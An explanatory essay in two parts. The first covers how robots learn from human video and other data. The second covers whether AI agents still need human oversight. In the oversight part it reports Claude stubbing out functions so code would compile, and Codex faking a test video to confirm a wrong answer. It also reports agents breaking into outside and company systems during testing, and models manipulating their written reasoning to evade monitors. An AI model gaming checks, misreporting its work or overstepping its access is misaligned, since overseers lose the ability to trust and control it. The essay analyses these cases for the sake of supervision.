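Goldberg's comparison assumes that an hour of handling objects teaches about as much as an hour of reading, but nobody knows whether it does. An hour of reading at 240 words a minute is about 19,000 tokens. A robot that receives 100 movement commands a second gets 360,000 in an hour, along with video. Most of those commands barely differ from the one before, so the robot's hour may not contain more information even though it contains far more data.

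The way children learn suggests that physical skill needs much less than 100,000 years of data. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 hours, or two and a half years, of experience, and can pick up a glass and do up buttons. Evolution gave the child a head start and excellent hands. But the child also learned to talk without reading 11 trillion words, so the amount of data that today's language models use is a poor guide to how much a skill requires.

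Goldberg thinks the 100,000-year estimate may be too low rather than too high. He says researchers believe that robots are harder to train than language models.

A robot also doesn't have to start from nothing. A model trained on a lot of video can already predict that a cup will fall when nobody holds it, and may need robot recordings only to learn how its own arm works. The hope behind "That Alien Message" is that a clever enough mind can infer what its data leaves out, and researchers have been able to test this idea with robots.

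### Learning from ordinary video

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model from Meta that learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts of each clip. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train an added component to predict how the arm's movements would change the camera's view.

To give the robot a task, they showed it a photograph of the result. The model tried out 800 possible movements in its predictions, kept the ones that came closest to the photograph, and repeated this ten times with better guesses. The arm then made the best movement, and the process started again. They tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings, against Octo, a model trained on over a million recorded robot movements:

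| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

A few days of robot data combined with a great deal of video worked better than a much larger collection of robot data. But the test had only 20 attempts per task, so a score of 65 percent could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent. The robot did better at moving objects than at just grasping them, which makes sense only because the researchers gave it extra photographs of the intermediate steps.

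The method also took 16 seconds to plan each movement, so an 18-step task took nearly five minutes. The researchers had to try several camera positions before one worked. Faster chips would shorten the planning time, but they wouldn't improve the robot's skill at grasping a box, which had a one-in-four chance of success.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence studied when robots benefit from watching people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) trained models on different amounts of robot data, then added video of people doing tasks in settings the robots had never seen. The video didn't help models trained on a narrow range of robot data, but for those trained on a wide enough range, it nearly doubled success in the new settings.

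Physical Intelligence's explanation is that as the robot data became more varied, the model began to represent human hands and robot arms in similar ways, so what it learned about one applied to the other. On this evidence, human video complements robot data but can't replace it.

### Turning a human hand into a robot gripper

In 2026 researchers turned to first-person video from head-mounted cameras, which shows people's hands from about the angle at which a robot sees its own. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how to use such video.

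They started with about 104,000 hours of footage and threw away more than half, because the hands were out of view, the estimated movements were jumpy, or nothing was happening. About four fifths of the remaining 50,000 hours came from the internet. Software then estimated the position and angle of each wrist and how far the hand was open:

openness = (*d* − *d*closed) / (*d*open − *d*closed)

Here *d* is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If the tips are 1 centimetre apart when the hand is closed and 9 when it is open, a distance of 5 centimetres gives an openness of 0.5, and a robot's gripper can open halfway. Each hand needs eight numbers: three for its position, four for its angle and one for its openness.

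None of the eight values measures force. A hand holding a ripe tomato and a hand crushing a ball of paper of the same size have the same openness value, so the model has to learn the difference in force from what it sees or from a real robot.

Ma and colleagues trained models on human video, then on recordings of a robot doing the test tasks. They tested the robot with a different tablecloth and lighting. Without the human video, it succeeded in 2.5 percent of its attempts at four tasks, so it had learned little more than how to work on one particular table. With 50,000 hours of human video, it succeeded in 67.5 percent.

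The robot did much worse on tasks for which it had no specific training. A model trained on 14,600 hours of general robot data succeeded in 20 percent of its attempts at 20 such tasks. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5 percent, a large relative gain, but the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Extra hours helped more when they added new tasks and places than when they repeated old ones.

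### How much more video would help

Several groups have measured how robot performance changes with the amount of human video, and all found steady gains as it grew. *EgoScale* (2026), from Nvidia, used more than 20,000 hours of human video, plus a small amount of matched human and robot data, and raised average success by 54 percent over a robot without that preparation. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased the human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps while keeping the robot data the same, and success on four real tasks rose at every step.

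*HumanScale* (2026) compared human video with robot recordings and concluded that, for preparing a model, the human video can be the better of the two. As the amount *D* grew from 100 to 5,000 hours, the model's error in predicting a robot's movements fell like this:

error = *a* − *b* × ln(*D*)

Each doubling of the data therefore removes the same amount of error. Going from 100 to 200 hours reduces error by as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000, which takes 25 times as many additional hours of data.

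The largest experiment so far comes from a company that already has robots working in hotels and laundromats. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which learned from more than a million hours of first-person human video, or about 114 years. It saw no robots at all at this stage. gmagazine gives the results from the company's technical report. Dyna trained versions on four amounts of video, and then gave each version at most ten hours of robot data per task on 14 tasks:

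| Hours of human video | Mean score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

Key turning is the most striking result. A researcher who had stopped at 100,000 hours might have concluded that a robot could never learn it from video.

The average improved more slowly. Before the models had seen any robot data, their error in predicting robot movements followed a power law:

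error = 0.306 × *D*^(−0.0713)

Ten times as much video cuts this error by about 15 percent, so halving it would take nearly 17,000 times as much. Success at tasks can improve faster than the error falls, because a small gain in accuracy may be enough to get the key into the lock. On average, the score rose by 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. If that continued, Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would bring it to about 85 percent. This rough extrapolation suggests that more video of the same kind would produce a much better robot that still made plenty of mistakes.

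Another of Dyna's experiments is more directly relevant to internet video, almost none of which comes with a record of how the hands moved. When the company added 50,000 hours of video without such records to 50,000 hours with them, the error on robots fell by about two thirds. When it added 750,000 hours without records to 250,000 hours with them, the error fell by only 16 percent.

These results conflict with those of Kareer and colleagues, who found that human video helped only after varied robot training. Dyna benefited from human video without any robot data at the start. The most likely reason is that Dyna used much more video, but the companies also used different kinds of model and trained them in a different order. In both cases, the robot still needed some robot data before it could work.

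Topic Queue's robot-learning newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives reasons for caution about Dyna's results. Dyna ran and scored its own tests and hasn't released the model. Most news stories reported that success rose from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent, but that was on only one factory task. However, the newsletter adds that *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, found the same steady improvement up to about 53,000 hours of human video, and that the finding is harder to dismiss because two independent groups have reported it.

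There should be enough video for more experiments like this. If one hour in 300 on YouTube were usable, YouTube would supply another million hours. Those hours are hard to find because most videos don't show a person's hands from that person's own viewpoint. *ZEGO* (2026) describes a way to search the web for videos that do.

### Recording people with better instruments

Generalist, an American company, collects most of its data by giving people cheap wearable devices, such as a pair of handheld grippers, and recording them at work in homes, warehouses and factories. This method requires no robots, and the company doesn't rely on existing video. The grippers resemble a robot's, so the recordings show the movements more exactly than a video can. The people also work at normal speed, while operators who steer a robot tend to be slow because of delays and poor visibility.

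By April 2026 Generalist had more than half a million hours of such recordings, or about 57 years. Its GEN-1 model learned from these and then from about one hour of robot data for each task. The company compared it with GEN-0, its model from the previous November, and with a version that had no preparation:

| Task | No preparation | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
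| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. GEN-1 could also fold a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier systems. At that speed, a robot with a 99 percent success rate would spoil about three boxes an hour. Only some factories could tolerate that. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent, and it chose which ones to show.

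This is the best evidence that the data gap matters less than it sounds. If each new task needs an hour of robot data, 1,000 tasks need 1,000 hours, which one robot could record in six weeks. But Generalist got the first half a million hours from people it had equipped to record them. So it has shown that robots don't need to collect most of the data, but it hasn't shown that the internet already contains that data.

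### Simulation

A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one and never breaks anything. *OpenWAM* (2026) drew on one simulated collection of about 7,400 hours, compared with about 1,900 hours from Open X-Embodiment, a well-known collection of real robot recordings from 21 institutions.

Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny dents and on friction that changes with microscopic bumps in the surface. Nobody can measure these well enough to simulate them, so a robot trained in simulation learns to pick up an object that behaves slightly differently from the real one.

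In a project called GAUGE, described by Topic Queue, researchers compared three widely used simulators with measurements of real objects in 14 kinds of task. None of the simulators was accurate in all of them. Errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids. Models that generate video did no better. The objects in their videos followed believable paths but sped up and slowed down incorrectly.

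Some engineers now train the simulator itself on video. *DreamDojo* (2026) used 44,000 hours of first-person video to build a model that predicts what will happen when a robot moves. Such a model may capture some effects that nobody knows how to write as equations, but it can't easily capture forces that aren't visible in the video. Its predictions are therefore likely to be worst where ordinary simulators also fail.

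### Learning through practice

A robot can also improve by trying a task repeatedly if it gets feedback on how well it is doing. Paying people to judge every attempt would be expensive, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to score the attempts.

RynnValue learns from recordings in which each moment is labeled with the time left until the task was finished. The trained model can then watch a new attempt and estimate how much remains to be done. If the estimate falls, the robot is making progress, and if it jumps, something has gone wrong, such as a dropped cup. This feedback raised robots' success rate on real tasks from 52.5 to 72.5 percent.

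Dyna used a reward model for its first robots. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that earlier systems had typically needed human correction after an hour or two. Physical Intelligence says its π*0.6 model became faster and more successful through practice.

Practice supplies information that video leaves out, because the robot feels the results of its own movements, or at least sees them. But practice happens in real time, so faster thinking can't shorten it, just as it couldn't shorten the concrete tests. A robot that almost never succeeds also has little to learn from. Practice therefore works best as a last stage, after video or demonstrations have taught the robot to succeed about half the time.

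### How good robots are at unfamiliar work

Most impressive demonstrations show a robot doing something it was specifically trained to do. Generalist's newest model, GEN-1.5, needs very little such training. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot attempting each task immediately after a single example lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten simple tasks, including opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of examples and a little extra training, it succeeded 83 percent of the time.

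After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot also swept with a banana when it had no other tool. Given a dustpan, it picked the block up and tipped it into the bowl, though as far as the company knows, nobody had shown it a dustpan used that way. In some cases, the robot could copy a task after a person demonstrated it with bare hands in front of its cameras.

Results published between April and November 2026 give a rough picture:

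| What the robot had for the task | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task, only a picture of the goal (Ma and colleagues) | 20 | 30.5% success |
| One example of a few seconds (Generalist) | 10 | 59% success |
| Five minutes of examples (Generalist) | 10 | 83% success |
| About an hour of robot data (Generalist) | 3 | 99% success |
| Up to ten hours of robot data (Dyna) | 14 | 53% mean score |
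| Training on the task, but in a new workplace (Dyna) | Customers' work | 87% met the standard |

The rows can't be compared in detail because each group chose its own tasks. Dyna's robots had more data per task than Generalist's but scored lower, presumably because turning keys and tying ropes is harder than folding boxes. Still, the rows show fairly clearly that robots often fail at a task they haven't practised, manage simple ones after a short lesson, and become reliable only at tasks someone has trained them for.

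Dyna's last result shows how much a change of location matters. Both its old and new models met the standard nearly every time in the company's building. At customers' sites, the old model met it 46 percent of the time and the new one 87 percent. The new model learns to predict video as well as movements. Dyna says it trained both models on matching data, so the improvement probably comes from the new type of model rather than from extra human video.

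Household chores are harder than these figures suggest because they take many steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 83 percent of the time would complete a six-step chore about one time in three, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. So a general-purpose robot servant still looks some way off, though a robot that learns a new factory job in a day is close.

Progress has nevertheless been faster than the sceptics expected. In September 2025 Goldberg said no robot could change a light bulb. Less than a year later, Dyna's robots were unscrewing bottle caps, though only half the time, and Generalist's were opening jars. Brooks's essay had cited Holson's list of challenges for a "robot Olympics", such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence announced in a post about that contest that it had solved a series of very difficult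 handling challenges. It did this by training its model further, so the result counts more against Brooks's pessimism than against his view that robots need the right data.

### Robots that pay for their own data

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts it will happen within ten years. In the meantime, he recommends what he calls "Good Old-Fashioned Engineering", which means building a robot from separate parts, each based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and repair one at a time. Combining these parts with learned skills can make a robot reliable enough for someone to buy. The robot then records data while doing paid work, and this data improves it and prepares it for similar jobs.

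Waymo's driverless taxis work this way, and so do Ambi's sorting machines. In 22 years of combined work, Ambi's machines have handled more than 100 million parcels, or about one every seven seconds per machine. Each machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. At three drops an hour, a machine drops about one parcel in 170, which a warehouse can evidently tolerate.

At Ambi's average pace of five and a half years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years would take about 18,000 years, so the plan depends on collecting data faster. If the annual amount doubled each year, it would take about 14 years. The first customers would also have to want robots for a wide range of jobs, or the data would be as narrow as Ambi's parcel data. Goldberg expects robots to move from each job to similar ones, as Ambi's did from sorting parcels to stacking them. In January 2026 he still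 expected steady progress, one application at a time (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*).

Karl Pertsch, who helped organise Open X-Embodiment and worked on the Physical Intelligence experiment, agrees about the economics. He told Davison that human data alone "is not a silver bullet", and that robot data will become much cheaper once income from working robots covers the cost of collecting it.

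### The debate over whether data is enough

At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data will solve robotics, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the debate and appeared in *Science Robotics* on the same day as Goldberg's editorial.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for teaching robots with data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Rus thinks equations work in a controlled setting but fail in a kitchen, where nobody can write down how every object will behave. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples. As his team added examples from other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers would once have had to program.

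Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling worried that a system without one may work and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard said that robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary without limit, so adding data blindly would produce fragile robots. Park thought researchers could use the laws of motion and force to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg wanted both models and data, because robots in his examples that learned only from raw data failed in unusual cases that a physical model would have predicted.

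The two sides were closer than the motion suggests, since nobody on the data side argued that video alone would be enough. In Rus's laboratory, volunteers cook while wearing sensors that measure fingertip pressure, the forces in their joints and where they look. Tedrake said that robots need sensors for force and touch. Brooks would presumably approve, since he objects to learning from video, not to learning in general.

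Results since then support the view that robots can learn physical skills from data. Robots that learned mostly from recordings can now open jars and sweep up with a banana, which engineers would have struggled to program. Their safety is still disputed, because a robot that improvises may also do something nobody wanted. Generalist itself calls unplanned behaviour a strength and at times a liability.

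It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a roboticist who once doubted the data-driven approach, gives falling equipment costs as a practical reason the approach is winning. A four-armed kit for recording demonstrations now costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single arm did when the author was a student. The author still expects human demonstrations to reach their limits, after which robots will have to learn from their own attempts.

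### A test of video alone

None of these experiments shows a robot learning a reliable new skill from internet video alone. Researchers could test this by training a model on internet video, then letting a robot arm move freely for a few hours so that the model learned how the arm works without seeing it do any useful task. Outsiders would choose 50 tasks that depend on force, such as peeling a boiled egg, plugging in a cable or tightening a screw without stripping it. They would test the robot in homes and workshops the researchers had never visited, with at least 20 attempts at each task.

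A second robot would have the same training plus recordings from people wearing pressure-sensing gloves. If the first robot succeeded 95 percent of the time, Goldberg and Brooks would be wrong about what video leaves out, and most of the data gap would disappear, because the video already exists. If the first robot failed and the second succeeded, touch would be the missing data. Companies could record it, but that would take years and cost a great deal of money. If both failed, the most likely problem would be the robots' hands.

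It would also help to track, year by year, how much robot data a new skill needs. In some of Generalist's tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. If the amount needed keeps falling, people who expect the limits to be overcome will have been right about robots. If it levels off at around an hour for easy tasks and stays at ten hours or more for hard ones, robots will spread only as fast as people can teach them each job.

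## Does AI still need constant human oversight?

Robots have to learn most new jobs from people, but agents can already do many computer jobs without special training. Whether someone has to watch them depends on which of two risks that person is there to prevent. An agent might make a mistake, such as leaving a bug in a program, or it might do something it shouldn't, such as breaking into a computer to finish its task.

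Agents make far fewer mistakes than they used to, at least on work that a computer can check, and engineers have stopped watching much of that work step by step. But fewer mistakes don't reduce the second risk, that an agent will deliberately deceive people. Perfect arithmetic doesn't prove that an accountant is honest, and a dishonest agent would be harder to catch if it were more skilled.

### Time horizons

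The best-known measure of how much an agent can do by itself is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR sets each task's length by having skilled people attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which it crosses 50 percent.

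In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year.

A person would need 27 hours, more than three working days, to do a task at this horizon. The agent may finish much sooner, and it fails half the time, so the horizon doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave an agent alone.

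The exact figure is also uncertain, because METR has had few very long tasks to test with. Of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But people differ a lot in how fast they work. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

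Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this finding isn't a reason to dismiss the recent progress.

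### From half the time to nearly every time

Few employers would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the horizon, then:

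chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 54-hour task a quarter of the time. The formula also works in reverse. The longest task that the agent would complete 80 percent of the time is:

*t* = 27 hours × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 27 × 0.322 ≈ 8.7 hours

For 99 percent success, the multiplier is 0.0145, which reduces 27 hours to just under 24 minutes. So an agent that completes half of 27-hour tasks might still need someone to check its half-hour tasks if its user can accept only one failure in a hundred.

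The main evidence for this model is that it fitted agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks well, even though it uses only one number for each agent. A natural explanation is that a long task consists of many small ones, and if failing any of them ruins the whole task, each added one lowers the chance of success.

But the constant-failure-rate model is too optimistic about short tasks. METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), give a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon would be 44 minutes.

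In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more general curve to the same kind of data:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. For GPT-5, a *k* of 0.6 gives 21 minutes at 80 percent success, much closer to METR's 25. For a 27-hour horizon, the two formulas give:

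| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

One possible reason for the falling rate is that some tasks contain a step that the agent can't do. It fails these even when they are short, but it can keep going for a long time on the others. Hamilton's *k* for people is lower still, at about 0.37. A person would therefore do better than a model with the same horizon on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones.

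The 99 percent row deserves little confidence. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. If that ratio held here, the horizon would be nearly half an hour instead of a minute and a half. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires 99 percent reliability.

The choice of formula also affects forecasts. To complete an eight-hour task 99 percent of the time, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of about 550 hours if the failure rate is constant, or about 9,300 hours if *k* stays at 0.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 550 hours in about 16 months and 9,300 hours in about two and a half years. Both dates are fairly soon, but they assume that the trend continues and that real work resembles METR's tasks.

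### A rewrite led by one engineer

Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Many of its bugs came from memory-management mistakes that another language, Rust, rejects before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate the whole program in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 60 times as much labour. At normal prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000.

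Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in a good result. But Anthropic's programming tool has run on the new version since June, and he says hardly anyone noticed.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the method on three files. After that, one copy of Claude translated each file and two others looked for mistakes, without Sumner approving each step. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. When the same mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

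A person still had to supervise the run. About two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude started undoing one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that compiled, meaning the computer could turn it into a program it can run. Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

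Rewrites often overrun because other programmers keep adding features to the old version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years. An 11-day rewrite mostly avoids this problem.

### Everyday work needs more help

The Bun rewrite was unusual because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Agents that help with OpenAI's research still often need people to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent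 of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates for comparable models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

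The exact ratios are doubtful. Naam's benchmark figures are partly extrapolations from a different index, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded. Some of the tasks researchers gave the agents may also have been impossible. Still, a large gap is plausible, because METR's tasks have clear instructions, while a colleague's request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw.

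OpenAI's results also fit badly with a constant failure rate. Under Ord's original formula, an agent that completes 46 percent of three-hour tasks should complete 80 percent of 52-minute tasks. The agent reached 80 percent only on 12-minute tasks. The two figures may define success differently, but the gap is consistent with Hamilton's analysis.

The amount of human help AI needs seems to be falling. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers each spent eight hours of their own working time trying to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. This was a pilot with a single task, so the saving may differ on other tasks.

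### What automatic checks do

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99 percent of the time, and a single error ruins the job. The agent succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If an automatic test catches nine in ten errors and the agent can then correct them, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the agent succeeds about 90 percent of the time. With the test, the same model can do jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate.

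Developers can also use such tests in training, by rewarding a model whenever its answer passes. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. So agents tend to be most skilled at the work that computers can check most easily.

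Bun had excellent tests, with more than a million comparisons between what the program did and what it should do. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so Sumner could run them on both versions. The first attempt to compile the new code produced about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs for the agents. Once the program ran, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

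Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, a necessary instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the feature worked in the test version but broke in the version for users.

Without a good test, an agent can be wrong for a long time before anyone finds out. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (danluu), a programmer describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find which change to a program had caused a bug. No existing test could detect the bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then claimed to have confirmed its latest answer with a test. The programmer asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried both versions himself, he found that Codex had built an artificial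 set-up to fake the result.

The agent then answered correctly, and danluu says it still saved a lot of time. He could also check the claim by running the program, whereas a manager who asks for a forecast of next year's sales can't check it until next year.

Judgement is harder to check than code, and models are worse at it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For this kind of work, an expert may need almost as long to check an answer as to produce one, which would use up most of the time the agent saves.

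*How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (danluu) says that agents have made it easier than ever to reach a given standard of quality, but that software seems to be getting worse. If so, many developers are supervising agents less without adding better checks.

### When the agent succeeds at the wrong thing

The agents that broke into systems during testing in 2026 were competently pursuing the goals their testers had set, so more skilful agents would have got further. An ordinary test wouldn't have stopped them, because it checks whether a program works, not whether the agent stole a password along the way.

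Such behaviour can also go unnoticed for months unless somebody monitors outgoing network traffic, as AISI's security team did. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for that long.

On 20 July, OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to train models. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the computing power used for that kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models used about 85 percent of what was freed. So a company can restrict its most dangerous model and still use most of its chips.

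Supervisors can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, or complete a task without writing down anything useful. A record of which files an agent opened and which computers it contacted is harder to fake, as long as the agent can't edit it.

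### The cost of approving every step

One way to prevent harmful actions is to make the agent ask for approval before every step. Suppose a job has 200 steps, and each takes the agent 5 seconds to do and a person 30 seconds to approve. The agent works for about 17 minutes, but the whole job takes nearly two hours. Making the agent ten times faster only cuts the total to an hour and 42 minutes, as Amdahl's law predicts.

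If only four of the 200 steps could do serious harm, the person could approve just those. The job would then take about 19 minutes, or less than 4 with the faster agent. This may also be safer, because someone who has just approved 150 harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

People at OpenAI can no longer watch every step its AI agents take. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work, so a researcher who did nothing but check agents would have about 19 minutes to review each hour of the agents' work.

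### Three kinds of supervision

Constant supervision means a person follows the work as it happens and can correct any step. Sumner came close to this, though he watched the process and a sample of the output instead of every line. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that more human work will consist of controlling AI.

When people approve only risky steps, the agent works alone until it reaches an action on a list, such as deleting data, spending money, contacting a new outside computer or changing a system that customers use. It then has to wait for approval. Sumner kept one such step, merging the new code into Bun, for himself. Before merging, he made sure the tests were really running.

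In a spot check, a person reviews a sample of the finished work. This kind of supervision takes the least human time, and it suits mistakes that are common and fixable. If 5 percent of an agent's reports contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 will include at least one about 92 percent of the time.

Spot checks are a poor defence against rare and dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found its first three break-ins in six of about 141,000 runs. A reviewer reading a random 1 percent of the runs would have had only a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six. A rule that every agent must stop and ask for approval before contacting an unfamiliar computer could have caught them all, provided that software outside the model enforced it and whoever received the requests knew which computers were real.

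To justify moving from constant supervision to approval of risky steps, an employer needs evidence about both mistakes and harmful actions. For mistakes, supervisors could record every correction they make and whether an automatic test would have caught the error. If they watched 300 typical tasks and found no serious error that the tests had missed, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1 percent. For harmful actions, security experts should try to make the agent get round the approval rule, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and check that the rule still holds when the agent tries to break it.

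Moving from approvals to spot checks makes sense when people can undo anything the agent does, or when the possible damage is small. An agent that sorts photographs on an offline computer, with copies of every picture stored elsewhere, needs no approvals even if its developers know little about its motives. Approvals matter more for an agent that can send money or change a power station's controls, because finding a problem a week later may be too late.

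A good record alone would rarely justify dropping approvals for such an agent. Anthropic's review found a rate of one break-in to outside systems per 23,500 runs. To be 95 percent confident that a new model's rate is lower, a company would need about 70,000 runs without an incident. Those runs would have to include real opportunities to misbehave, and the model would have to be unable to tell it was being tested. The company would also have to repeat the test for each new model, because one model's clean record is only weak evidence about its successor.
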